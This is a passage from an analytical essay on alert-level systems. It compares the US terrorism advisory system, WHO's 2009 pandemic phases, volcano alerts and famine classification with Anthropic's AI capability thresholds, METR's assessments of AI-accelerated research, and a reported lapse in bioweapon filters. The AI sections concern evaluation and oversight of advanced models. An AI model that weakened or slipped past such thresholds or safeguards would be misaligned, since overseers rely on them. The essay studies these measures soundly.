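Napolitano announced the replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, on 27 January 2011. Under it, DHS would issue an alert only when it had information about a specific or credible threat. Each alert would summarise the threat, describe what the government was doing and recommend steps for the public, businesses and local governments. It would carry an end date, which DHS could extend if it learned more. Some alerts would go only to the police or the companies affected.

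The new system still has levels, but it displays one only while an alert is in force. An alert is "elevated" if the threat is credible but DHS has only general information about its timing and target, and "imminent" if the threat is credible, specific and very near. Counting the absence of an alert as the lowest state, there are three levels, as the task force had suggested.

Britain, by contrast, began publishing its threat level in 2006. Before that, it warned the public only of specific threats that people could act on, an approach that Shapiro and Cohen contrast with the American one.

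Specific warnings have risks too. Shapiro and Cohen point out that a specific warning can expose the source of the intelligence. It can also reassure everyone who does not receive it, just when the terrorists may be looking for an easier target. The group that bombed Bali in 2002, for example, had first considered the American embassy in Jakarta but found it too well protected.

### The record to 2026

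For more than four years DHS issued no alerts. Grossman's Stanford thesis, *The Problem of Warning* (2015), describes the system as silent since its inception. DHS issued no alert even in April 2013, when two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon and the authorities asked people in and around the city to stay indoors during the search for them, although few situations could have fitted an "imminent" alert better.

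One likely reason for the silence is that officials seldom have details they can publish. If they know who is planning an attack and where, they will usually try to arrest the plotters, and a public warning might tip the plotters off. With much less information, they cannot meet the criteria for an alert. Israel issued 578 specific warnings in 2005, but it faced far more frequent attacks than the United States.

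In December 2015 DHS added a weaker notice, the *bulletin*. According to DHS's *NTAS Frequently Asked Questions*, bulletins cover general trends and developments when no threat is specific or credible enough for an alert. This reversed the principle of 2011, since DHS could now warn the public without specific information about a threat.

Under the system that replaced the colour code, DHS had issued at least 12 bulletins by the end of 2025, and probably several more, but apparently no elevated or imminent alerts. HSToday's *DHS Issues New Terror Alert ‘Bulletin’ After Orlando Attack* reports that the second announcement of any kind was the bulletin that followed the shooting at an Orlando nightclub in June 2016.

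Some of the bulletins read much like a standing level. One described the country as "engaged in a generational fight against terrorists", according to WSVN's *Homeland Security bulletin warns about armed drones threat to aviation*, although it also named drones as a tactic to watch for. DHS issued seven bulletins between January 2021 and the end of 2022. The seventh replaced one that was about to expire and warned of a continued "heightened threat environment", according to Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence*. That headline calls the bulletin an alert, which suggests that the distinction between the two had barely caught on, even in the security trade press.

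The bulletin of June 2025, issued after American strikes on Iran, again used the phrase "heightened threat environment", while DHS (2025) announced that there were "no specific credible threats against the homeland". The much-criticised orange alert of July 2005 was issued in almost exactly the same circumstances. But this time DHS gave its reason, the conflict with Iran, and its *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) set an expiry date of 22 September. DHS seems to have let it lapse. So although bulletins came close to being a permanent yellow alert in 2021 and 2022, they have not stayed that way.

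The lack of a standing level caused a different problem in 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a larger attack on Iran. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion article by the security consultant Charles Sowell, complained the next day that DHS had issued no warning. The system's website carried a notice that it had not been updated since 17 February because of a lapse in federal funding. A reader could not tell whether DHS saw no new danger, had not decided, or had no one to publish a bulletin. A coloured level on a website that nobody was updating would have been no more reliable, and it would have looked current. In September a DHS spokesperson was still describing the threat as "heightened", according to ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026).

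### Plans without a ladder

When the colours were given up, institutions mainly lost the common set of labels around which they had prepared. Suppose a city's underground railway has a written plan for orange, under which managers cancel leave, double patrols and remove litter bins from the platforms. When the level changes, they can start within the hour. If they instead receive a two-page bulletin about a heightened threat to crowded places, they first have to decide which of these steps it calls for. The bus company and the stadium next door have to make the same decision and may reach different answers.

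Plans could still conflict under the colour code. Shapiro and Cohen describe a large city that planned to evacuate its people into a neighbouring state after an attack with a radioactive bomb. The city had not told the neighbour, whose own plan for a red alert included closing the highways. In two national exercises, in 2003 and 2005, participants were unsure what specific agencies would do during a red alert.

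Shapiro and Cohen therefore wanted to keep the levels but fix how they worked. A colour by itself would trigger only cheap steps that are useful in any emergency, such as updating telephone lists. The government would request expensive measures by name and by region, choosing from a list it had already negotiated with states, cities and companies. The list might include armed escorts for certain chemical shipments and a doubled guard at particular factories. The parties would also agree in advance how strong the intelligence had to be for each measure. A factory manager asked to double the guard could then infer how serious the evidence was without seeing it.

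This would take a lot of negotiation, so the proposal was to start with the 46 most threatened urban areas and make federal grants conditional on taking part. Institutions could do something similar under the present system by attaching plans to "elevated" and "imminent" alerts. But after 15 years without an alert of either kind, they have had little reason to write such plans and no chance to try them out.

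## Can anyone tell when a threshold has been crossed?

An alert level changes only when somebody notices that the trigger variable has crossed its threshold. If the threshold is poorly defined, people with the same facts may disagree about whether it has been met. The measurements may also be too rough to settle the question, or an accurate answer may arrive after the danger has changed. Health officials had these problems with swine flu in 2009, and AI developers now have them when assessing whether their models could help make biological weapons or automate research.

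### One virus, many death rates

WHO declared its highest pandemic phase in June 2009 based on how far the virus had spread, and assessed severity separately. The severity estimates took months to settle.

*Critically Ill Patients With 2009 Influenza A(H1N1) in Mexico* (Domínguez-Cherit et al., 2009) covers 899 patients admitted to six hospitals by the start of June. Of these, 6.5% became critically ill, and 41% of the critically ill died. In September experts were still quoting fatality estimates of 0.3–2.5% of confirmed cases. Later estimates, which also allowed for people who were never tested, were 0.01–0.03%. Anyone who took the September figures as the risk to an ordinary person with flu would therefore have overestimated it by a factor of 10 to 250.

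All of these figures could be correct, because each is the number of deaths divided by the size of a different group. Suppose 27 people die in one city's epidemic.

| Group counted | People in it | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who fell ill | 135,000 | 0.02% |
| Cases confirmed by a laboratory | 4,000 | 0.7% |
| Patients admitted to hospital | 1,000 | 2.7% |
| Critically ill patients | 65 | 42% |

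A hospital manager needs the last two rows to decide how many ventilators to rent. The first row, which a government needs when deciding whether to vaccinate everyone, takes longest to work out because many people with flu never see a doctor. Researchers have to find them through household surveys or blood tests for antibodies, which appear only some time after infection.

The September range of rates, from 0.3% to 2.5%, covered Categories 2 through 5 of the five-category American severity index. It excluded only Category 1, where the later estimates fell.

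Governments could not wait for the answer. Flu vaccine takes about five or six months to produce once scientists have chosen the strain, so countries had to order by early summer to start vaccinating in October. Britain announced agreements for up to 90 million doses in May, and France ordered 94 million in July. The Mexican hospital study came out in October, when some countries were already vaccinating. France cancelled 50 million of its doses the following January.

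A clearer definition would have stopped people from comparing death rates with different denominators, but it would not have produced the first row of the table by May. For the purchasing decision, a contract the buyer could cancel cheaply was worth more than a better estimate in September.

### Biological weapons and the burden of proof

AI developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before it harms anyone, but only indirectly. No responsible developer would let a team try to build a pandemic virus to find out whether a model's advice works, so developers use biology questions or watch people attempt related laboratory tasks with harmless materials.

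Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. The policy at the time required Anthropic to show that the lower level was safe, so this uncertainty was enough to raise the level.

Triggering a response when the evidence is unclear is a sensible way to deal with weak measurement. It deliberately accepts false alarms, and how many are acceptable depends on how burdensome the response is. Anthropic found that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost. A rule that stopped all training whenever the evidence was unclear would be much harder to keep, particularly now that Anthropic's biological tests have reached their "zone of ambiguity".

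Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the response to a level is in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company had raised its level, but from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations.

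### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct public evidence comes from a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

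Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. On the individual task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the others succeeded, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the help could have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

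This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that they gave no dangerous help. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI help raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. A developer worried about one determined person in a thousand would want to know about much smaller effects.

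The trial was also slow compared with the pace of AI development. It began in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the same month Anthropic issued a risk report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. A larger trial would be more precise, but recruitment would take longer, so the model tested would be even older by the time the results came out.

In 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for helping people with basic training make known biological weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached its threshold for novel biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

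Anthropic rewrote the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. Under the current policy, a model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do what would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in a world with only the AI models of 2023. The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. This definition is fairly precise, but a direct test would have to compare teams with and without such a specialist over a whole weapons project, which would be illegal and slow.

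### What counts as double the rate of progress

The threshold for automated AI research has a different problem. The developer can observe its own progress, which is what it cares about, but it has struggled to define what would count as crossing the threshold.

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

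- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in the overall capabilities of AI.
- The comparison is with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computers.
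- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer triples its computing power in a normal year and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Growth of this kind multiplies, so two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, and a developer moving at double the rate would achieve 81× in one year. In general, for a speed-up of k,

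$$\text{annual scaleup} = 9^{k}$$

By this definition, a company that went from 9× a year to 18× would have sped up by a factor of only about 1.3, though it might think it had doubled its progress.

Doubling progress requires more than doubling what researchers get done. In the same example, if computing power still grows threefold, better algorithms have to supply the other 27×, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithms would need to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so faster researchers do not bring proportionally faster results. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.

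Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten, because the easy discoveries run out sooner when people make them faster. Staff at Anthropic informally estimate that its internal models speed up their work about 12 times, which fits, although Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain. A company that asks its staff how much faster they work is therefore measuring something several times larger than the quantity in the threshold, and it needs a model of research to convert between the two.

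### Five versions in two years

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into one threshold for automating the work of junior researchers and another for dramatic acceleration. It replaced both in the general rewrite of February 2026, then revised the new version in April and again in July. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications, though some altered the substance.

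Under the earlier wording, people who agreed on all the numbers could still have disagreed about whether the threshold had been met. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools restore it. AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened without it, yet the company is moving no faster than before. In its July revision, Anthropic decided that such a case does not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

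The policy does not specify how likely a doubling must be, or how soon it must come, to count as something Anthropic "expects". A 55% chance within two years might be enough, or it might take a 90% chance within six months. Britain's terrorism threat levels also don't specify a probability or timeframe, but Anthropic's threshold is about its own work, so Anthropic could publish both without giving terrorists anything to exploit.

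### Sixteen staff and a factor of 1.97

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed that section of the report in the spring and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic's models had done so well on its tests that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the case therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

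METR had found in its own research that people answer such surveys inaccurately. This one also covered only 16 people. Even if they were a random sample and had all given the same answer, as many as one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed. METR also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before that point.

By August Anthropic was measuring the acceleration more directly. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company wrote there that its central estimate was just under two and more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure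 could plausibly exceed two.

METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In the policy's example, a speed-up of 1.97 corresponds to 76× a year, and a speed-up of two to 81×. No available measurement could distinguish between them, so "about two" would have been more informative to say publicly than "less than two". METR found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

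### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the acceleration itself. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

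The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the confidence interval for the central estimate, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives results from other analyses of the data. The last column applies each figure to the policy's ninefold example.

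| Analysis | Speed-up | Equivalent scaleup in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result from alternative methods | 1.1 | 11× |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 | 22× |
| Central estimate (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | 1.9 | 65× |
| *Anthropic's threshold* | *2.0* | *81×* |
| Highest result from alternative methods | 2.9 | 585× |

The threshold lies well inside the range of results. METR's staff had other evidence for their judgement, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also tentatively estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. This estimate matters for the automation condition, which requires only that a substantial contribution be plausible.

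People outside the company had even less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at the model Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. Adding more unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, concluded from the published report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold had already been crossed.

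METR's work is strong evidence that progress had accelerated, but it could never have been strong evidence that the pace had exactly doubled. A policy that imposes serious duties at 2.0 but not at 1.9 requires more precision than these data can provide.

### A trend takes time to appear

Even a perfect index would show a change late. Suppose a developer's models normally gain one point a month, and the rate suddenly doubles. Any one score can be off by three points. After three months the models have gained six points instead of three, and the difference is still no larger than the possible error. The developer may need half a year to be confident, by which time it has made a year's progress at the old rate. The scores also come from finished models, so they reflect research from months earlier.

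Tests also become less informative over time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of software tasks that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. If dangerous abilities in biology grew at that pace, which nobody has established, they would increase almost fivefold in the eight months between the start of the novice trial and its publication.

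*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the documents for Anthropic's planned sale of shares. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Met by expectation

In the third version, on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written in the Mythos 5.2 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

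The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. Weather services also issue warnings before snow falls, and acting on expectations is the right approach when measurements arrive late. But weather forecasters publish what they expect and when, so everyone can see within days whether they were right. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or by what date. Forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish. Outsiders could argue about the estimate of 1.97, but they have almost nothing they can use to check the declaration.

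Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. An amended share prospectus is a strange place to declare a level that is supposed to warn other developers and governments.

### What Anthropic did next

The declaration did not automatically stop any training. Anthropic plans security projects, logging and outside review for this threshold. Its policy also calls for systematic assessments of its models' alignment, partly by examining their internal workings. The company also aims to improve its own testing of safeguards until it finds more weaknesses than all the outside participants in its reward programmes combined.

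Anthropic had begun some of this work before November, so it is hard to tell which steps the declaration caused. In the filing, the company wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. It voluntarily paused releases of new advanced models the same month. Amodei also reported that outside evaluators had begun working inside the company, as it had committed to earlier in the autumn.

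Anthropic's duty to get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic declares the threshold met for the company as a whole based on what it expects, but Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it, that duty may not yet apply to any model it has released. Its promise to delay when no competitor is close is broader, because it also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently" develop.

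Anthropic could use several thresholds instead of relying so heavily on one uncertain one. Its policy already suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, each with a less demanding version of the same safeguards. For example, an estimated speed-up of 1.5 might require outside review, and a speed-up of 2.0 might require the strictest security. The review could then have been under way while METR and Anthropic were still disagreeing about 1.97 and 2.0.

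## Does tying a response to a level distort the declaration?

Anthropic judges whether its models have crossed a threshold, and it also bears the burden of whatever the threshold requires. Most declaring bodies are in a milder version of this position. They know what raising the level will trigger, and that may affect whether they raise it.

The case for binding a response in advance is that it makes action prompt and hard to dodge. During a pandemic, governments all want vaccine at the same time, and one that waits until then to negotiate joins the back of the queue. A government that already has a contract can have its order take effect on the day of the trigger. Both sides need a trigger that neither controls, such as an alert from an outside body. Otherwise the buyer could deny that the trigger had been met, or the manufacturer could insist that it had.

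The objection is that tying a response to a level gives the outside body reasons to delay or rush its declaration that have nothing to do with the danger. If it thinks the response excessive, it may wait for more evidence than it would otherwise want. If it favours the response, or gains from it, it may declare too soon. Other people also have more reason to press for the level they want, as local leaders did when bargaining over England's COVID-19 tiers.

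### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters use a simple rule to decide when an uncertain danger justifies action. Acting costs C whether or not the danger arrives. Doing nothing costs nothing if the danger stays away, but if it arrives, with probability p, it causes a loss L that action would have avoided. The average cost of doing nothing is therefore pL, and it makes sense to act when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

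Suppose that ordering vaccine costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 10. The order is justified once the probability of a serious epidemic passes 10%. Closing schools and businesses costs 6 and would avoid a separate loss of 10, so closures are justified only above 60%. (The rule that Bilinski and colleagues proposed for COVID-19 levels is the same one, written in terms of the relative costs of missed and false alarms.)

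If a single alert level triggers both responses, no threshold suits both. At 10%, the country pays 6 for closures that avoid an expected loss of only 1. At 60%, it orders the vaccine far too late. With any threshold in between, it orders the vaccine too late and imposes the closures too early.

Bundling the two responses also changes when a conscientious official should declare. Together they cost 7 and avoid a loss of 20, so the official should declare once the probability of the event reaches 7/20, or 35%.

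| Probability of a serious epidemic | Vaccine order alone (cost 1) | Closures alone (cost 6) | Both or neither (cost 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Saves 0.5: don't act | Saves 0.5: don't act | Saves 1: don't declare |
| 20% | Saves 2: act | Saves 2: don't act | Saves 4: don't declare |
| 40% | Saves 4: act | Saves 4: don't act | Saves 8: declare |
| 70% | Saves 7: act | Saves 7: act | Saves 14: declare |

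At 20%, the official withholds an alert that would have justified the vaccine order, and at 40%, imposes closures that aren't yet worthwhile. An official can make either mistake while acting in good faith and judging the danger correctly.

A ladder with one level at 10% and another at 60% would solve the problem in this example, but the problem is harder to solve when many people use the same ladder, because their costs differ. Papale points out that diverting an aircraft around volcanic ash costs so little compared with losing the aircraft that even a very small probability of ash justifies it. Evacuating a city is far more expensive, and the same rule, which divides the cost of the evacuation by the losses if people stay and the volcano erupts, gives a much higher threshold.

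The threshold can also depend on how long an evacuation takes and how the probability might change during that time. Papale describes a calculation for the 1631 eruption of Vesuvius in which allowing for both lowered the threshold by 13% and would have led to the call to evacuate six days earlier.

### The vaccine contracts of 2009

Declaring phase 6 activated governments' "sleeping contracts" to buy vaccine. Britain had such contracts with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter, and Germany had one with GlaxoSmithKline. According to Honigsbaum's *Putting pandemics in perspective*, the declaration triggered orders for billions of dollars' worth of vaccines and antiviral drugs. Phases 5 and 6 called for the same main actions, so the contracts accounted for much of the practical difference between them.

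They also gave critics a motive to point to. In a December 2009 motion to the Council of Europe, quoted in *Contestation and the Council of Europe*, Wolfgang Wodarg demanded that the definition of a pandemic "must not be under the influence of drug-sellers". Some critics went further and accused WHO of rushing into phase 6 to enrich manufacturers.

The review committee under Harvey Fineberg rejected this. It reported in the World Health Organization's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011) that WHO had delayed declaring phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. The committee interviewed WHO staff, advisers and industry representatives, and read internal documents, including confidential legal ones. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to, and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence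 either.

WHO had made the suspicion worse by keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret until August 2010. Mara (2010), in *WHO Declares Flu Pandemic Over; Experts Behind Response Revealed*, reports that six of the 16 people named had declared interests, including past consultancies and contract research for drug companies. WHO judged that none of these interests justified excluding anyone. According to Honigsbaum, Paul Flynn, who wrote the Council of Europe's report, responded to the review by saying the issue had always been conflicts of interest rather than malfeasance.

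The review committee could not rule out financial motives, but the timing of the declaration is hard to reconcile with the accusation. An organisation that wanted to activate the contracts could have made the declaration weeks earlier and defended it on the evidence.

Contrary to the critics, the epidemiologist Heath Kelly thought the link between the declaration and vaccine manufacture was partly responsible for the declaration's delay. Mackenzie's recollection that the contracts made the Emergency Committee more cautious supports this view. So the contracts probably did distort the declaration by delaying it. Nobody can say how much of the delay they caused, because several countries were also pleading with WHO to wait for proof of transmission. The delay may not have held up every order, since Britain had announced its agreements in May.

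Kelly would have based the decision about vaccine on a separate severity index. Governments might then have ordered much less vaccine, or none. Honigsbaum would keep the link to the alert but add a severity test, suggesting for the sake of argument that WHO should declare phase 6 only if more than 1% of patients die. That test looks too strict for a vaccine order, since even the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 would not have met it. It makes more sense for expensive measures such as long closures. WHO's 2013 guidance came closer to Kelly's remedy by no longer tying national action to the global phases.

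### What volcano scientists consider when they set a level

Countries tie responses to volcano alert levels to very different degrees. Fearnley and Beaven (2018), in *Volcano alert level systems*, describe several arrangements.

| Place | What the level covers |
|---|---|
| United States, New Zealand | The volcano's current activity, with no advice on what to do |
| Japan | Danger areas, the extent of evacuation and the activity expected |
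| Indonesia | Likely effects on nearby communities, with help in carrying out actions for each level |
| Montserrat | Access restrictions for each zone of the island |

The American scale for hazards on the ground has four levels, which in rising order are normal, advisory, watch and warning. A parallel scale for aviation uses green, yellow, orange and red. Since the levels don't require any particular response, American scientists should have little reason to declare a higher or lower level than they think the hazard warrants.

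In *Standardising the USGS Volcano Alert Level System*, Carina Fearnley examined whether tying responses to alert levels distorts the choice of level. Between 2007 and 2009, Fearnley interviewed scientists at all five American volcano observatories and people who used their alerts. The official documents based the level on volcanic activity alone, but nearly all the interviewees from the Geological Survey's volcano programme talked about the part risk to people played in choosing it.

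Other organisations had attached their own responses to the alert levels. Many airlines rerouted flights at orange or red, which used more fuel. Emergency managers matched their actions to particular levels, so the scientist in charge of an observatory might hesitate to declare a watch if the planned response was too drastic for the event. At orange, every observatory except Hawaii's also had to monitor around the clock, which was expensive.

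In 1997, during unrest at Long Valley in California, the scientist in charge nearly raised the alert level from green to yellow. A women's downhill World Cup race was due on Mammoth Mountain later that week, and cancelling it unnecessarily could have been devastating for the town. The scientist waited a few hours, and the activity died down. The race was not the main reason for waiting, but the scientist called it one of the "insidious kind of things that inevitably influence what you decide".

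Scientists may also have reasons to keep a level high. One interviewee mentioned speculation that observatories sometimes left levels slightly raised to gain a bigger profile in Washington, but had never had this confirmed. Others insisted that they would go to orange if the volcano's activity warranted it, whatever the effect on anyone else. These interviews are good evidence that scientists think about the consequences of a level, but they don't show how often this changed the level they set.

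Many users of the alerts told Fearnley that observatories also had a reason to wait for greater certainty, because a change of level counted as a formal warning under federal law. Scientists could still share their doubts informally by telephone without changing the official level, because a call was not a formal warning. Alerts can also have consequences that are not in any response plan. The Society for Risk Analysis' *The Potential Economic Impact of Volcano Alerts* (2021) summarises research suggesting that house prices can fall when an alert stays above normal for a long period of unrest.

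A variant of the cost-loss rule shows how such pressures could move a threshold. Suppose that a scientist expects blame k for a false alarm and m for a missed one. To keep the expected blame as low as possible, the scientist should raise the level when

$$p > \frac{k}{k+m}$$

If the blame for a false alarm, k, is 1 and the blame for a missed event, m, is 9, the threshold for raising the level is 10%. If raising the level also empties a ski resort, k might rise to 6, and the threshold becomes 40%. But people who rely on the alert to start an evacuation will also be angrier if no alert comes. If m rose to 54, the threshold would return to 10%. Tying a response to the level therefore delays the alert only if it increases the blame for false alarms by a larger proportion than the blame for missed events.

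### How often levels rise before eruptions

If fear of false alarms dominates, many eruptions should begin before an alert is issued. Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014) compared alert levels with the start of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013 in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*.

| Category | What happened to the level | Eruptions |
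|---|---|---|
| Missed | It did not rise before or during the eruption | 75 |
| Too late | It first rose after the eruption began | 76 |
| Premature | It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 |
| Almost | It rose beforehand, but not to high alert | 28 |
| Timely | It rose in steps to a suitably high level | 10 |

Only the last two categories count as appropriate, and they cover 38 eruptions, or about one in five. The share was about 30% for larger eruptions. Winson and colleagues suggest that observatories worry too much about premature alerts, and advise them to raise levels freely even when still uncertain.

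Comparing 151 missed or late alerts with five premature ones makes observatories look more reluctant to raise alerts than they were, because it leaves out the times when they raised a level and no eruption followed. These made up a third of all the alerts they issued. Winson and colleagues reasonably count them as appropriate because the volcano was restless, but a mayor who had evacuated a town might still call them false alarms.

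Reluctance is also only one possible explanation for the late alerts. Small eruptions may give almost no warning. Equipment made a large difference, as 14% of alerts were appropriate at volcanoes with basic monitoring and 43% at those with good monitoring. Winson and colleagues inferred reluctance from the overall pattern rather than measuring it. A more direct test would compare countries where a level prescribes evacuation with countries where it doesn't, but they did not break down their results that way.

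In one case, the response seems to have determined the level. In 2013 Indonesian scientists kept Sinabung below the highest level even as it sent ash 7 to 10 kilometres high, because few people on the ground were in danger. They waited until the lava dome at the summit was likely to collapse, when evacuation would be in proportion to the risk. That was probably right for the villagers, but it would have misled anyone who read the level as a measure of volcanic activity.

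### Papale's case for separating the two decisions

Papale thinks the advice to raise levels freely confirms the problem. Papale argues that a volcano does not change in four or five steps, so alert levels are useful only because people attach actions to them. A scientist who changes the level is therefore making a decision on society's behalf, which most countries have not authorized scientists to do. Papale wants scientists to publish probabilities instead. Elected officials would then choose the probability at which to close a road or evacuate a district, and could call those thresholds alert levels.

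During a simulated crisis in 2014 at Campi Flegrei, near Naples, scientists estimated daily the probability of an eruption within a week. Under the cost-loss rule, an airline should act at a fraction of a percent and a mayor at a much higher probability, and such estimates could let each do so. Papale accepts ordinary alert levels for aviation and for volcanoes that threaten few people, where precautions cost little and elaborate calculations aren't worth the trouble.

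Fearnley and Beaven reply that scientists cannot confine themselves to science when they communicate with people who have to act. In their interviews, users treated the level mainly as a sign of urgency and a cue to pick up the telephone. They also preferred early, uncertain information to a polished statement. One complained that in 2004 officials in the Cascades had debated the wording of an announcement when people needed to know at once that something had changed. Fearnley and Beaven therefore recommend regular meetings and jointly written plans, so that each side knows what the other will do at each level.

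Both sides are partly right, and their proposals are compatible. A probability is of little use to an emergency manager who has never discussed what to do at 5%. But discussion doesn't remove the pressure that Fearnley documented, and may increase it, because scientists learn exactly what each level will trigger. Publishing probabilities wouldn't remove it either, since a scientist who knows that the mayor will evacuate at 20% can report 15%. But other people can eventually check published probabilities against what happened. If eruptions follow 40 of every 100 forecasts of 15%, scientists have been understating the risk. One volcano erupts too seldom for such a test, so observatories would have to pool their records.

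### Famine: strict thresholds and no bound response

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which UN agencies, aid organisations and governments use to rate hunger, separates the level from the response almost completely. It has five phases, and an area reaches the last of them, famine, when it meets three published thresholds:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
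- At least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a camp of 500,000 people, the third threshold means 100 deaths a day. If analysts lack data for one of the three thresholds, they can still classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" when the other two are clearly met and the remaining evidence suggests that the missing one is too. A committee of independent experts reviews each finding. No treaty obliges anyone to send food, open a border or stop fighting after a famine is classified.

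On 1 August 2024 the committee concluded that there was famine in Zamzam, a camp for about half a million displaced people in the Darfur region of Sudan. Two weeks later, Sudan's government agreed to reopen a border crossing with Chad for aid. But the camp lay in a war zone, and the first UN food convoy after the finding did not reach it until late November. By the end of December the IPC had identified famine in five areas. In April 2025 a paramilitary force captured Zamzam and most of its people fled.

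Governments still contest IPC famine findings, even though no response is tied to them. Sudan's government suspended its cooperation with the IPC in December 2024, just before the wider famine finding came out. When the IPC found famine in Gaza City and its surroundings in August 2025, Israel rejected the finding and accused the IPC of lowering its standards. Governments resist the word "famine" because it shames them, even if it doesn't oblige them to act. Because the thresholds are published, outsiders can check such accusations against a fixed standard, provided that somebody can still collect the data.

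By December 2025 the IPC no longer found famine anywhere in Gaza. The improvement followed an October ceasefire that let in more food. The classification had not required the ceasefire or the additional food.

Strict thresholds make a famine declaration credible, but they also delay it. In Somalia in 2011, about half of the roughly 260,000 deaths came before the declaration. The cost-loss rule suggests tying some responses to a lower phase. Donors could automatically release money for food and clinics at the phase before famine, when the cost is small compared with the lives at risk. The experts could then keep the strict definition of famine without holding up that aid.

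## Did binding levels control COVID-19?

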